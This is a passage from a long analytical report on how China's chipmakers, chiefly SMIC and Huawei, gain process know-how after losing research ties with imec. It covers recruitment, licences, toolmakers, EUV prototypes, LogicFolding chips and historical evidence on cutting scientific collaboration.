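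N+3 had a precedent too, in Intel's 10 nm process, which also did without EUV, used the same ratio of wires to gates, and put contacts on top of the gate. Intel was years late with that process, so knowing the approach was not enough to make it easy. But SMIC has so far been following companies that had already shown that something similar could work. Its record at 7 nm is therefore weak evidence of how it would manage without research partners on a process nobody had tried.

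### What is left of "SMIC got there anyway"

The restrictions did not stop SMIC from making 7 nm-class chips. N+3 is better evidence of this than the N+2 chip in the 2023 phone, because SMIC had begun work on N+2 before it came under restrictions. N+3 shows that SMIC could keep improving its process without EUV and with little or no help from imec. It doesn't show that SMIC has reached 5 nm, since TSMC's 5 nm process fits about a fifth more transistors into the same area.

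SMIC also makes these chips in volume, at least for phones. Whether it can make large AI chips in volume depends on how many defective chips its customers and the Chinese government are willing to pay for.

The claim that SMIC lost no time is much weaker, because money and hired engineers may have made up for a delay. If Jones's 2023 goal was realistic, N+3 came about two years late for reasons other than the lack of EUV, and the end of research collaboration is probably one of the smaller ones. SMIC was following a path that TSMC and Intel had already taken, so it needed a research institute less.

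## How process knowledge reaches China by other routes

Joint research was only one of the ways SMIC could learn how other companies make chips. It has also hired their engineers, read published papers, bought machines and process licences, and studied finished chips. TSMC has twice accused SMIC in court of taking trade secrets. Most of these routes bring in different knowledge from a consortium, though hiring comes fairly close. If they all brought in the same knowledge, closing the consortium would do little to slow China.

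### Engineers from TSMC and Samsung

SMIC has recruited from TSMC since its earliest years. TSMC first sued SMIC in December 2003, alleging that it had hired more than 100 TSMC employees and asked some of them to bring trade secrets. SMIC's best-known later recruit, Liang Mong-song, knew the FinFET processes of both TSMC and Samsung.

Recruits bring tacit knowledge from their old employers' factories. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examined where later patents citing important semiconductor patents came from. Inventors in Silicon Valley drew on local inventions more than the geographic spread of chip research would predict, while those in most other regions didn't. The paper also tracked the careers of major patent holders and found that local knowledge flows depended on engineers changing employers.

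That supports hiring as a route, though less strongly for China. An engineer who moves from Taiwan to Shanghai mostly loses the network of former colleagues that an engineer changing jobs within Silicon Valley keeps nearby. Citations also track ideas already written down in patents, so they measure tacit knowledge only indirectly.

Recruits also need a finished factory where they can use what they know. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2020 that Wuhan Hongxin (HSMC), a Chinese start-up, and a related company had each hired more than 50 people from TSMC. HSMC's chief executive, Chiang Shang-yi, later became SMIC's vice chairman. HSMC planned to make 14 nm and 7 nm chips but ran out of money and collapsed without selling any. Its failure is not a good measure of how much its engineers knew, because its factory was never finished. SMIC had a finished factory and a large research staff who could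 learn from the newcomers.

### The American rule on people

In October 2022 the United States tried to close part of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, required "US persons" to get a licence before shipping, transmitting or servicing items that would help a Chinese factory develop or make advanced chips. US persons include citizens, green-card holders and anyone in the United States. The rule applies even to foreign items that American export law would not otherwise reach. Technical information counts as an item, so an American at SMIC could break the rule by passing on a recipe that came from Japan. The bureau said it would normally refuse licences, but would judge applications case by case for factories in China whose owners are based in the United States or certain allied countries.

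The bureau expected the main provision to produce five extra licence applications a year, but Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, warned that it could affect hundreds of Chinese-American executives. American employees reportedly began resigning within days from YMTC and CXMT, China's leading memory-chip makers. Semiconductor Digest also lists resignations at a Shanghai research centre's factory. A commentary from RSIS (2022), a school of international studies in Singapore, names ICRD, the Shanghai research institute, among the organisations struggling with the rule. The rule may therefore have weakened a possible replacement for imec as well as the factories.

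Early reports probably exaggerated the exodus. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* later reported that the restrictions would probably affect fewer Americans than first feared. Tom's Hardware's *Two execs of China-based chipmaking tools producer resign to meet U.S. requirements* reports that two executives at AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines, resigned to comply, which cut its core technical team from nine to seven. AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, who had worked at Intel, Applied Materials and Lam Research, stayed on as an American. People could get around the rule by changing nationality. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Yin had given up US citizenship to regain Chinese citizenship.

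Few people will go that far, but those who do are likely to be the most committed to staying, and they take decades of American experience with them. The rule also doesn't cover Taiwanese or Dutch engineers who have no American status and work outside the United States, so SMIC's main source of recruits stayed largely open.

### The EUV prototype and the engineers who built it

China's attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine is the best recent evidence of what hired engineers can do. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), former ASML engineers in a secret Shenzhen laboratory finished a prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. This account relies on anonymous sources, two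 of whom knew the project.

Those sources said that reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project also got parts from old ASML machines and second-hand markets, and it used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It also started with the knowledge that EUV works, which ASML lacked when it began.

Many of the recruits were Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML. Some received identity cards in false names. ASML's employees sign confidentiality agreements, but the company has difficulty enforcing them abroad, and European privacy law limits how closely it can track former employees. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment over stolen secrets against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

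The veterans couldn't supply the optics. The prototype lags mainly because the researchers have struggled to get anything like the mirrors of Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes ASML's optical systems. ASML's engineers know how to use a Zeiss mirror in a machine, but not necessarily how to polish one. Hiring a company's staff seems to transfer knowledge of the work they did, but much less about what the company bought from others. The same gap appears in older machines. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that China's flagship DUV machine uses Zeiss lenses sold only to ASML.

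The Shenzhen project is also trying to record some of this knowledge. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and those who succeed receive a bonus. If that works, the project will depend less on its retired experts. The videos may be enough to copy a part, though they won't show why it was designed that way.

By late 2026 the prototype was still far from factory use. In July, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) described it as years from production. In August, James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) described it as a prototype that had not yet produced chips. In late September, Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV, according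 to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026).

In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source that it says is 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use sources of about 250 watts or more. If light power limits a machine's speed, the 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long as a 250-watt one to expose each wafer.

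Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, and people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) covers machines in large-scale commercial use. It takes the late 2030s as its starting point because ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 but began commercial production with EUV only in 2019. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade. China could make its first EUV chips in 2030 and not mass-produce them until the late 2030s.

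None of the know-how in the prototype had to come through a research consortium. Closing imec to SMIC wouldn't have stopped a retired ASML engineer from moving to Shenzhen, and keeping it open wouldn't have helped China much with the mirrors.

### What an imec paper leaves out

Imec publishes much of its research, and Chinese engineers can read it. In 2016 Mertens and colleagues at imec presented *Gate-All-Around MOSFETs Based on Vertically Stacked Horizontal Si Nanowires* at a leading chip conference. They had built a transistor whose channel is a stack of thin silicon wires, each completely surrounded by the gate. This design was a possible successor to the FinFET.

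The paper gives the diameter of the wires (8 nm), the length of the gate (24 nm) and several electrical measurements. One is the subthreshold swing, which is how much the gate voltage has to rise to increase the current tenfold while the transistor is nominally off. Lower is better, because the transistor then switches off more sharply. For an ordinary transistor at room temperature, physics sets a floor of about 60 millivolts:

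S_min = ln(10) × kT/q ≈ 60 mV,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. Imec measured 65 millivolts, so its gate controlled the wires almost as well as any gate could.

A competitor can also learn the general method. Engineers grow alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, cut them into fins and later etch away the silicon-germanium, which leaves the silicon wires suspended. They then fill the gaps with gate material. Mertens and colleagues did this with a gate process close to the one factories already used. A company that reads their paper learns that the structure works and can skip some of the alternatives.

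A factory would still need to know the process margins and how to remove all the silicon-germanium from every transistor without thinning the silicon. At the densities measured in teardowns, a chip the size of the Kirin 9000S has room for about 10 billion transistors. An assignee who worked on the experiment would know at least some of what the factory needs. But Samsung and TSMC were both imec partners with access to much more than the paper, and Samsung did not start producing chips with this general type of transistor until 2022, and TSMC not until 2025.

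Chip engineers rely on published work. *How Does Knowledge Flow?* (Appleyard, 1996) uses surveys to compare where people in the semiconductor and steel industries got technical knowledge from other companies. Public sources played a larger part in semiconductors than in steel, and a larger part in Japan than in the United States. This suggests that a company that has lost its private contacts can still learn from public sources. But the respondents already worked in the industry and could fill many of the gaps from experience. The surveys also can't show whether public information would be enough to run a new process.

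### What toolmakers and licences bring

A factory that buys a machine also gets some of what the machine's maker has learned at other factories, partly through the recipes the maker supplies.

*The Many Faces of Absorptive Capacity* (Lim, 2009) examines how chipmakers learned to replace aluminium wiring with copper. Copper conducts better, but it ruins transistors if it seeps into the silicon, and factories couldn't etch it as they had etched aluminium. IBM worked on the problem for more than a decade before announcing copper chips in 1997. Lim distinguishes three abilities a company might need to use outside knowledge: understanding of the underlying science, experience with the specific technology, and the ability to use knowledge already built into tools and recipes. The pioneers needed a good deal of the first two, which they built through their own research and links with universities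 and other laboratories. Later adopters could get more of what they needed from toolmakers.

If other techniques follow the same path, a consortium's knowledge loses its exclusivity as toolmakers turn it into products. That favours a follower such as SMIC, as long as toolmakers are allowed to sell to it and support their products. Since October 2022, American toolmakers have mostly not been allowed to do so at SMIC's advanced factories.

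Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance and software updates. After American toolmakers withdrew their staff, one industry executive estimated that a company like YMTC could run for at most three months without the toolmakers' updates, technology analyst Paul Triolo reported in an October 2022 article carried by WITA, a Washington trade association.

That forecast was much too pessimistic. YMTC laid off thousands of employees in January 2023, according to *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, but Huawei was using its memory chips in a phone in 2024. SMIC's N+2 chip for the Mate 60 Pro came out ten months after the American engineers left. Chinese factories had stockpiled spare parts, and they may have learned to do more of the maintenance themselves. An executive with direct knowledge of the business badly underestimated how well the factories would cope without one kind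 of help, which is a reason to be wary of confident claims about losing imec.

The service route also never closed completely. Dutch and Japanese companies could apparently keep their people on site until existing contracts ended. *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, from late 2024, explains that neither government could easily extend its export controls to people. American toolmakers still received licences to support some Chinese factories, though fewer than before. ASML told its American employees to stop serving Chinese customers, but it had many non-American engineers.

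Chinese toolmakers are slowly taking over some of this work. Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, has started producing immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The Straits Times reports plans for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC among the expected customers. James puts ASML's output at 130 a year. Aishengna's machines need more testing and remain well behind ASML's. They also won't come with lessons from TSMC's factories, because TSMC doesn't use them. SMIC would have to learn for itself how they behave, though its engineers could work with the machines' designers to do so.

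Chipmakers can legally acquire a process, not just the machines for it, by buying a licence. In December 2007 SMIC licensed IBM's 45 nm process, and it later worked with IBM on 28 nm. A licence comes with documents and usually some help from the seller's engineers, so it should be a better source of process knowledge than a paper or a visit to a pilot line. SMIC still needed about four years to start volume production at 45/40 nm, and three more to reach 28 nm.

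Getting technology from IBM did not always make other companies faster. Around 2000, Taiwan's UMC joined IBM and Germany's Infineon to develop a 130 nm process with copper wiring, but TSMC developed its own and got it into production first. A company with strong engineers can sometimes do better without a partner, perhaps because it designs the process around its own factory from the start. SMIC was much weaker than TSMC in 2007, so it had more to gain from a licence. It would have great difficulty getting another one for an advanced process, since American restrictions now cover technology as well as machines.

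### Finished chips and stolen documents

Teardowns are hard to restrict, since anyone can buy a phone, but much of the evidence of how a chip was made is gone before it leaves the factory. For example, a finished chip with nanowire transistors no longer contains the silicon-germanium that separated the wires during manufacturing. Engineers who haven't read imec's paper may have to guess that it was there. Neither the paper nor the teardown shows the temperature of each step or what happened to the wafers that failed.

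Stolen documents can fill more of these gaps than any other written source. TSMC first sued SMIC alleging that it had used stolen trade secrets and infringed patents. They settled in January 2005. SMIC agreed to pay $175 million over six years, and the companies licensed each other's patents. TSMC sued again in California in August 2006, claiming that SMIC had broken the settlement and was still using its secrets. A jury found against SMIC in November 2009. Within days, SMIC agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC about 8% of its shares, plus the right to buy roughly 2% more. SMIC's founder and chief executive, Richard Chang, resigned.

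If TSMC's account was right, SMIC had both the documents and more than 100 people who had worked with them, yet it remained years behind. Some of that lag came from having less money and fewer demanding customers. A stolen recipe also describes a process as it ran on another company's machines at the time of the theft, and TSMC kept improving its process. If anything, copying from documents should be harder now, because there are more steps to get right and fewer opportunities to buy matching equipment.

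### Whether the routes replace one another

Two routes are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that papers and teardowns alone would save SMIC four months on a problem, and joint research alone would save six. If having both saves only seven months, because they largely repeat each other, closing joint research delays SMIC by three months. If having both saves 14 months, because people from the joint project can explain the papers, closing it delays SMIC by ten. The existence of other routes is therefore not enough to establish how much closing joint research would slow SMIC.

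The best statistical study of the industry, *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, appears to support the critics of restriction. Irwin and Klenow (1994) analysed quarterly data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. They inferred costs from prices and output because companies don't publish what a chip costs to make. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another company making one.

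That sounds like a small spillover, but there are many other companies. Consider one that has made a tenth of all the chips of some generation. Counting its own output as 1 and everyone else's as 9, its useful experience is

1 + (1/3 × 9) = 4,

so three-quarters of it comes from rivals. Irwin and Klenow also found that knowledge spilled over just as much between companies in different countries as between those in the same country. A national border did little to contain it.

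But these results are hard to apply to SMIC today. The memory-chip makers of that period went to the same conferences, bought machines from many of the same suppliers and formed joint ventures with one another. The study measures the combined effect of all these contacts and can't show what would have happened if one company had lost several of them. It also found that experience with one generation usually helped little with the next, so what SMIC learned in the past may soon be of little use.

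The evidence on individual routes suggests fairly clearly that written knowledge and hands-on experience complement each other. The British laser builders needed contact with a working laser as well as the papers, and Shenzhen's engineers needed ASML veterans as well as ASML's parts. Lim's pioneers had to do their own research to use what others knew. I can find no comparable case in which a company learned a difficult new process from papers and finished products alone.

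Hands-on experience can also come from outside a consortium. A recruit from TSMC can explain a paper or a teardown about as well as an assignee back from Leuven, and can probably explain yield problems better. Different sources of experience can therefore at least partly replace one another, so what SMIC loses when one closes depends on how many others are still open.

Suppose a process depends on an unwritten detail, and each source has an even chance of supplying it, independently of the others. With n sources, SMIC's chance of learning the detail is 1 − 0.5^n. If it has recruits, foreign service engineers and a consortium, the chance is 87.5%, and losing the consortium lowers it to 75%. If the service engineers have already gone, losing the consortium lowers the chance from 75% to 50%, and if the consortium was the only source, from 50% to zero. In practice, engineers in the same industry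 tend to know the same things, so each loss is smaller than in this example. Still, the American withdrawal of 2022 probably made SMIC's remaining contacts more valuable.

On balance, the evidence suggests that China can find substitutes for research collaboration when other companies already use a process in their factories. SMIC could hire people with direct experience of TSMC's 7 nm process, and they were a better source of knowledge about it than imec, so closing imec to SMIC probably made little difference at that node. Substitutes are harder to find for techniques that no factory has used yet, because nobody has production experience of them and most of the people with any experience at all work at the leading chipmakers, their suppliers and the institutes that have shut SMIC out.

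## Whether the loss matters more at the next nodes

At 7 nm, SMIC could follow TSMC's and Intel's processes. Supporters of restriction can argue that it will have less to follow at the next nodes, because without EUV its processes must depart further from anything another company has put into production. Consortia help companies choose among untried options, which is known as pathfinding, so the main effect of losing imec may be still to come.

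### When the loss should show

Imec was founded to work three to ten years ahead of industry's needs. SMIC and Huawei gradually lost their ties to imec between about 2019 and 2024. The earliest research they missed would therefore have become useful around 2022, and research from 2024 will become useful by about 2034. A company that stays shut out also misses imec's later research, so the loss continues beyond 2034.

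The lead time is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036* explains that research can begin a decade before deployment, and imec presented its nanowire transistor six years before Samsung sold chips of that general type and nine years before TSMC did. Van den hove told the trade journalist Pete Singer that he expected a new generation every two to two and a half years. If imec's strongest work is three or four generations ahead, it leads the factories by 6 to 10 years, a slightly narrower range, and the research SMIC missed would reach production between 2025 and 2034. N+3 came out in November 2025, at the start of that period, so it provides little evidence about the effect of the loss.

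This calculation assumes that SMIC needs each technique when the industry's leaders do, but its phone chips have been nearly five years behind TSMC's. Adding five years moves the range to 2027–2039. The delay makes the loss smaller, because SMIC can try to hire people who have already used the technique at TSMC. The calculation also assumes that SMIC would have joined the relevant programmes and used the results. That is likely but not certain, since most of what is known about its work with imec concerns 14 nm and a plan for EUV that came to nothing.

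The loss should therefore be largest for techniques that SMIC needs about as early as the leaders do, or that the leaders never use.

### What comes after the FinFET

The FinFET's successor is the gate-all-around transistor, whose gate surrounds the channel completely, as in imec's nanowire design. Samsung, TSMC and Intel now make chips with gate-all-around transistors, usually using thin silicon sheets instead of wires.

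The next change is to supply power from the back of the wafer. In an ordinary chip, power and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. To move the power wires to the back, a factory builds the transistors, bonds the wafer face down to another one, removes nearly all of the original silicon and connects the power from behind. Intel does this in its 18A process. The signal wires left on the front don't have to be so close together, which would help a company that has to print them with DUV.

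The next step after that is to stack the two complementary types of transistor used in logic circuits, which normally sit side by side. No chipmaker has yet put this design into production. In imec's 2026 roadmap, as reported by Tom's Hardware, stacked transistors replace gate-all-around ones in about seven years, the spacing between gates stops shrinking in 2030, and the 0.3 nm node arrives in 2038. An earlier imec roadmap, described in Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age*, had the industry at 0.2 nm in 2036. If the leading chipmakers keep slowing down, SMIC could close some of the gap without getting any faster.

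That earlier roadmap pairs stacked transistors with metal wires 12 to 16 nm apart. Quadruple patterning with DUV can't get below about 18 nm even in theory. SMIC could not build imec's version of the design without EUV or another round of patterning, however much its engineers knew about it. At that node, the equipment controls would cause nearly all of the slowdown.

### SemiAnalysis's estimates for N+4 and N+5

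The nearer steps are more relevant. Ahmad and Wagner describe two processes that SMIC could develop after N+3 without EUV. Both are hypothetical, and their densities are SemiAnalysis's estimates rather than measurements or SMIC's plans.

For N+4, SMIC would cut the height of its standard cell from 228 nm to 198 nm by running four fine wires through each cell instead of five. It would also have to halve the gap between the two types of transistor, which Intel and TSMC have done on processes that use EUV. The spacing between gates would fall from 57 nm to 54 nm, about what Intel achieved at 10 nm without EUV. Density rises as the cell's area shrinks, so the estimate is

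113.4 × (228/198) × (57/54) ≈ 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre,

which is about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process. The price is more quadruple patterning. N+3 needs it for the finest wiring layer, and N+4 would need it for the third layer and probably the second as well. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible by itself but expect the whole to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3.

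For N+5, SMIC would move the power wiring and some of the transistors' contacts to the back of the wafer. That would allow a cell 170 nm tall with gates 53 nm apart, for an estimated 163.6 million transistors per square millimetre. That density would roughly match the less dense version of Intel's 18A, but at a much higher cost.

These figures show how many transistors would fit if everything worked, but not what the yield would be or when each node would arrive. N+3 reached phones 27 months after N+2 and raised density by 22%. N+4 would add another 22% and N+5 a further 19%. If each took 27 months again, N+4 phones would go on sale in early 2028 and N+5 phones in the spring of 2030. Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer. Even on a 27-month schedule, SMIC would reach 5 nm density more than seven years after TSMC.

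Other companies have used nearly all of N+4's parts, but nobody has combined them using only DUV. N+5 would be a bigger departure, since no company has put power delivery on the back of a wafer without also having EUV for the front.

### Whether imec would have the answers

Losing access to imec may do little to slow SMIC at N+4, where patterning is the main difficulty, and this is a problem for the argument for restriction. Imec's leading chipmaking partners have EUV, so they have little reason to pay for research into printing a third wiring layer with quadruple patterning. The more SMIC's process differs from the usual one, the less of imec's work applies to it.

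But some of imec's research doesn't depend on lithography, such as its work on how many wires to run for each transistor gate. SMIC uses three wires for every two gates and will have to decide whether to keep that ratio. According to Ahmad and Wagner, imec planned to present research at a 2026 conference on ratios as high as two to one, which could cut a circuit's area by up to 14%. SMIC can read the paper, but an assignee at imec would also have heard which ratios caused trouble. An assignee would likewise have heard about problems with thinning wafers, making contacts from the back of the wafer and removing heat from stacked chips.

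Imec has greatly expanded its facilities for this kind of work since it began winding down its Chinese projects. Its NanoIC pilot line, for technology beyond 2 nm, opened in February 2026 with funding from the European Union's chip programme. In its review of 2025, imec describes a plan to install almost 100 machines, including ASML's most advanced EUV scanner, which it expected in the second quarter of 2026. Chipmakers and toolmakers can use the line to test new process steps and get results sooner than on older equipment.

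NanoIC also serves chip designers who never enter the cleanroom. Its process design kit is a set of files describing the transistors, wires and memory cells of a 2 nm-class process. Designers can use it to lay out a chip for a technology that isn't yet available and find out what would limit the design. Imec ran training courses on the kit in June and September 2025 and added larger memory blocks to it that October.

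Chinese companies are unlikely to be admitted to NanoIC. Bartsch and Wessling report that the EU's main research programme now effectively excludes Chinese organisations, which used to take part with their own money, from some key areas. NanoIC belongs to a different programme, but the same governments fund it. If SMIC had kept its old ties to imec, it would have lost more from exclusion in 2026 than in 2020, because imec now has more to offer.

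A place at imec would probably be most valuable to SMIC at N+5, where it would need to learn a new set of steps. Most of these steps don't depend on EUV, and few people outside Intel, TSMC, Samsung, their suppliers and the research institutes have done them.

### China's own research on new transistors

Critics can reply that China no longer needs foreigners for early research. Bartsch and Wessling cite a tracker by ASPI, an Australian think tank, which ranks China first in research on 66 of 74 technologies. The measure is very broad, but Chinese work on new transistors is also strong.

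At the 2024 VLSI Symposium, a leading chip conference, researchers from Peking University presented the "flip FET". They made transistors on the front of a wafer, then turned it over and made more on the back. Most Western companies are pursuing a different way of stacking transistors. In 2025, another Peking University group published a gate-all-around transistor whose channel is made from an atomically thin bismuth compound instead of silicon. Also in 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a working 32-bit processor with 5,900 transistors made from molybdenum disulfide, another very thin material.

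These teams can invent new devices, so the claim that China can't do pathfinding without imec is too strong. But they worked at a very small scale. A phone processor has millions of times as many transistors as Fudan's chip. Imec also works on thin materials, and its partners get the results in a form closer to what a factory needs. In 2025 it reported record performance for one kind of tungsten diselenide transistor, which it developed with TSMC using steps that a factory could adopt. In Bits&Chips' account of the roadmap, such materials enter chips only after stacked transistors arrive, so neither side's work on them is likely to affect a product before the mid-2030s.

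Over the next few years, Chinese universities matter more as a source of trained engineers and of ideas like the flip FET. China is weaker at turning laboratory devices into factory processes, where imec's pilot line is strongest.

### Huawei's LogicFolding

Huawei's more immediate answer is to stack finished layers of circuits instead of shrinking the transistors. In May 2026 it proposed what it calls the Tau Scaling Law, under which designers improve chips by reducing the time signals spend travelling rather than the size of the parts. In the accompanying design method, LogicFolding, engineers split a circuit between two pieces of silicon, called dies, and bond them face to face, so that a signal can travel a very short distance vertically instead of a long way across.

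The connections have to be extremely dense for this to work. 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*, a report on a Huawei briefing in October 2026, says the first such chip has more than 50 million copper bonds spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. Huawei's rule of thumb is that the bond spacing must be less than three times the spacing of the chip's topmost wires. Those wires are 0.72 micrometres apart, so the ratio is about 2.1.

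Bonding equipment is easier to get than EUV machines. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* quotes B.W. Yang, a professor at Taiwan's National Tsing Hua University, as saying that machines for bonding whole wafers are less tightly controlled than those for bonding single dies. The Austrian company EVG is the leading maker of whole-wafer bonding machines, and the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech now supply bonding equipment too.

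Liao Heng, Huawei's chief semiconductor scientist, had invited outsiders to judge the idea by taking the chip apart. China Daily's *Western chip giants could hit their limits* (2026) reports that he predicted research firms' teardowns would show how far it narrows the gap with rivals.

### What the autumn 2026 chips showed

Huawei launched the Mate 90 phones on 1 October. Only the most expensive models have the new chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro. The Mate 90 and Mate 90 Pro use the Kirin 9030 and 9035, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (Chu, 2026).

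Teardowns confirmed that the chip has two bonded dies. In *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, Bùi reports that the upper die, which does the computing, appears to use N+3 and the lower one N+2, though neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this. So SMIC did not have a process denser than N+3 ready for Huawei's 2026 flagship. That isn't evidence of a delay, since N+2 was also in use for more than two years.

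The teardowns also suggest that Huawei has folded less logic than the name implies. The lower die holds mostly cache (fast memory for data in frequent use) and the circuits that communicate with the rest of the phone. AMD has sold processors with cache on a separate bonded die for years. Huawei's version is more ambitious, because the main blocks each span both dies and the connections are much denser. But putting memory under logic is easier than splitting the logic itself between dies, and Huawei still has most of that work to do.

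According to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), Huawei counts 238 million transistors per square millimetre in the Kirin 9050 Pro, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner point out that Huawei counts the transistors in all the layers but the area of only one. Divided between the two dies, the new figure is 119 million per layer, lower than the 9030 Pro's. Huawei fitted more transistors into the same space by using nearly twice as much silicon. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that a 2026 AMD chip made by TSMC would have 460 million by Huawei's method, well above the 295 million on Huawei's roadmap for 2031.

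The power savings are more impressive. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claim that the chip's main processor cores use 41% less power, its graphics 58% less and its AI circuits 66% less. TechSoda explains that the cores can run at 0.9 volts instead of 1.1 with equal performance. Switching power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so at the same clock speed this change would cut it by about 33%, which is most of the saving claimed for the cores. These are Huawei's numbers, and some of the gain comes from new circuit designs. Still, N+3 was much weaker on power than on density, so Huawei has improved the chip where it most needed to. The research firm Bernstein, quoted by IT之家, thinks the chip cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three.

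Yield is the obvious weakness. A factory that bonds whole wafers can't throw out the bad dies first, so any good die bonded to a bad one is wasted. At 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, the rate used earlier for illustration, about 79% of dies this size would work, but only 62% of pairs (0.79 × 0.79), before any losses from bonding. Huawei could repair some faulty memory, so the real loss may be smaller. If the yield were poor, one would expect a high price and use in only the top phones, though companies also save new chips for expensive phones for marketing reasons.

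LogicFolding is mixed evidence on whether research collaboration matters. Huawei put dense bonding into a mass-produced phone chip two years after imec said it had drastically reduced its Chinese work. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, relays a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, which once joined SMIC and imec in Shanghai, now wants to use the technology. That is better evidence of independent Chinese development than anything in N+3.

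But imec is working on the same problem. Its CMOS 2.0 plan, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*, also splits functions such as caches into separate layers. In 2025, imec showed how to reduce the peak temperature of memory stacked on an AI processor from 140.7°C to 70.8°C in a simulated training workload. 雷峰网 says Huawei still has to solve two problems, heat and yield. Access to imec could therefore still be useful to Huawei, though it doesn't seem to have been necessary for the first generation.

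### Signs to look for by 2030

The effect of losing research collaboration should be easier to see in techniques for which China has the machines. A growing gap in density between SMIC and TSMC would be weak evidence, because the lack of EUV would produce one even if imec had kept collaborating with China.

Delivering power from the back of the wafer is probably the best of these tests. Chinese factories can already bond wafers in volume for Huawei, so if SMIC has tried and still has no backside power process by the end of 2030, missing know-how would be a likelier explanation than it was at 7 nm. But SMIC might also lack the precise etching and thinning machines the process needs, or Huawei might decide that LogicFolding makes it unnecessary. A Chinese phone chip with backside power by 2030 would be strong evidence that SMIC can manage a difficult new step without a consortium.

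Teardowns might also reveal structures that a company adopted and then abandoned one process later, which should happen more often without pathfinding research. If N+4 or its successor drops something that imec's partners had already rejected, that would support the case for restriction. One example wouldn't prove much, since Intel and TSMC also reverse such choices.

N+4 itself is a rougher test. If it reaches phones by early 2028 and SMIC can make it in quantity, the critics will have a good case that lost research ties matter little even beyond 7 nm. A delay to 2030 would give supporters only a weak case, because more patterning could account for the whole delay.

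Because Huawei has published a schedule, critics could be proved right sooner. TechSoda lists targets of 3.39 GHz for the 2027 Kirin, 3.71 GHz for 2028 and 4.0 GHz for 2029, compared with 3.1 GHz in the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei already has the 2027 chip and says its tests have gone as expected. As of July 2026, it had not yet produced the 2028 and 2029 chips in silicon. If Huawei meets those targets at a reasonable power draw, and teardowns show the logic divided between layers, China will have done original process and design work that it could not have copied from a finished TSMC phone chip. If clock speeds stall and the lower die is still mostly memory in 2029, the first causes to check will be heat and yield, and imec's partners share research on both.

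## What cutting research ties costs each side

It may not be possible to tell from SMIC's chips before 2030 whether losing research ties slowed the company, and even then the evidence could be unclear. But governments have broken up scientific collaboration before, and economists have measured the effects on researchers. Although their studies count papers, citations and patents rather than working chips, they can compare researchers who lost foreign contacts with similar researchers who kept them.

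### The boycott after the First World War

The First World War split European science into two camps, and Allied scientists then boycotted colleagues from Germany and the other Central Powers. In *Frontier knowledge and scientific production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2017) compared scientists who had relied on frontier research from abroad with those who had relied on frontier research from home. Both groups lived through the war, so a gap that opened between them should mostly reflect the loss of foreign science.

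After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals and produced less Nobel-nominated work. They also introduced fewer new words that later appeared in patents, which suggests the damage reached technology as well as basic science. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%.

If chipmaking is similar, SMIC should lose more at future nodes than it did at 7 nm. But the war delayed foreign journals as well as keeping scientists apart. SMIC can still read imec's papers, so it has lost less than those scientists did.

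### Chinese researchers with American co-authors

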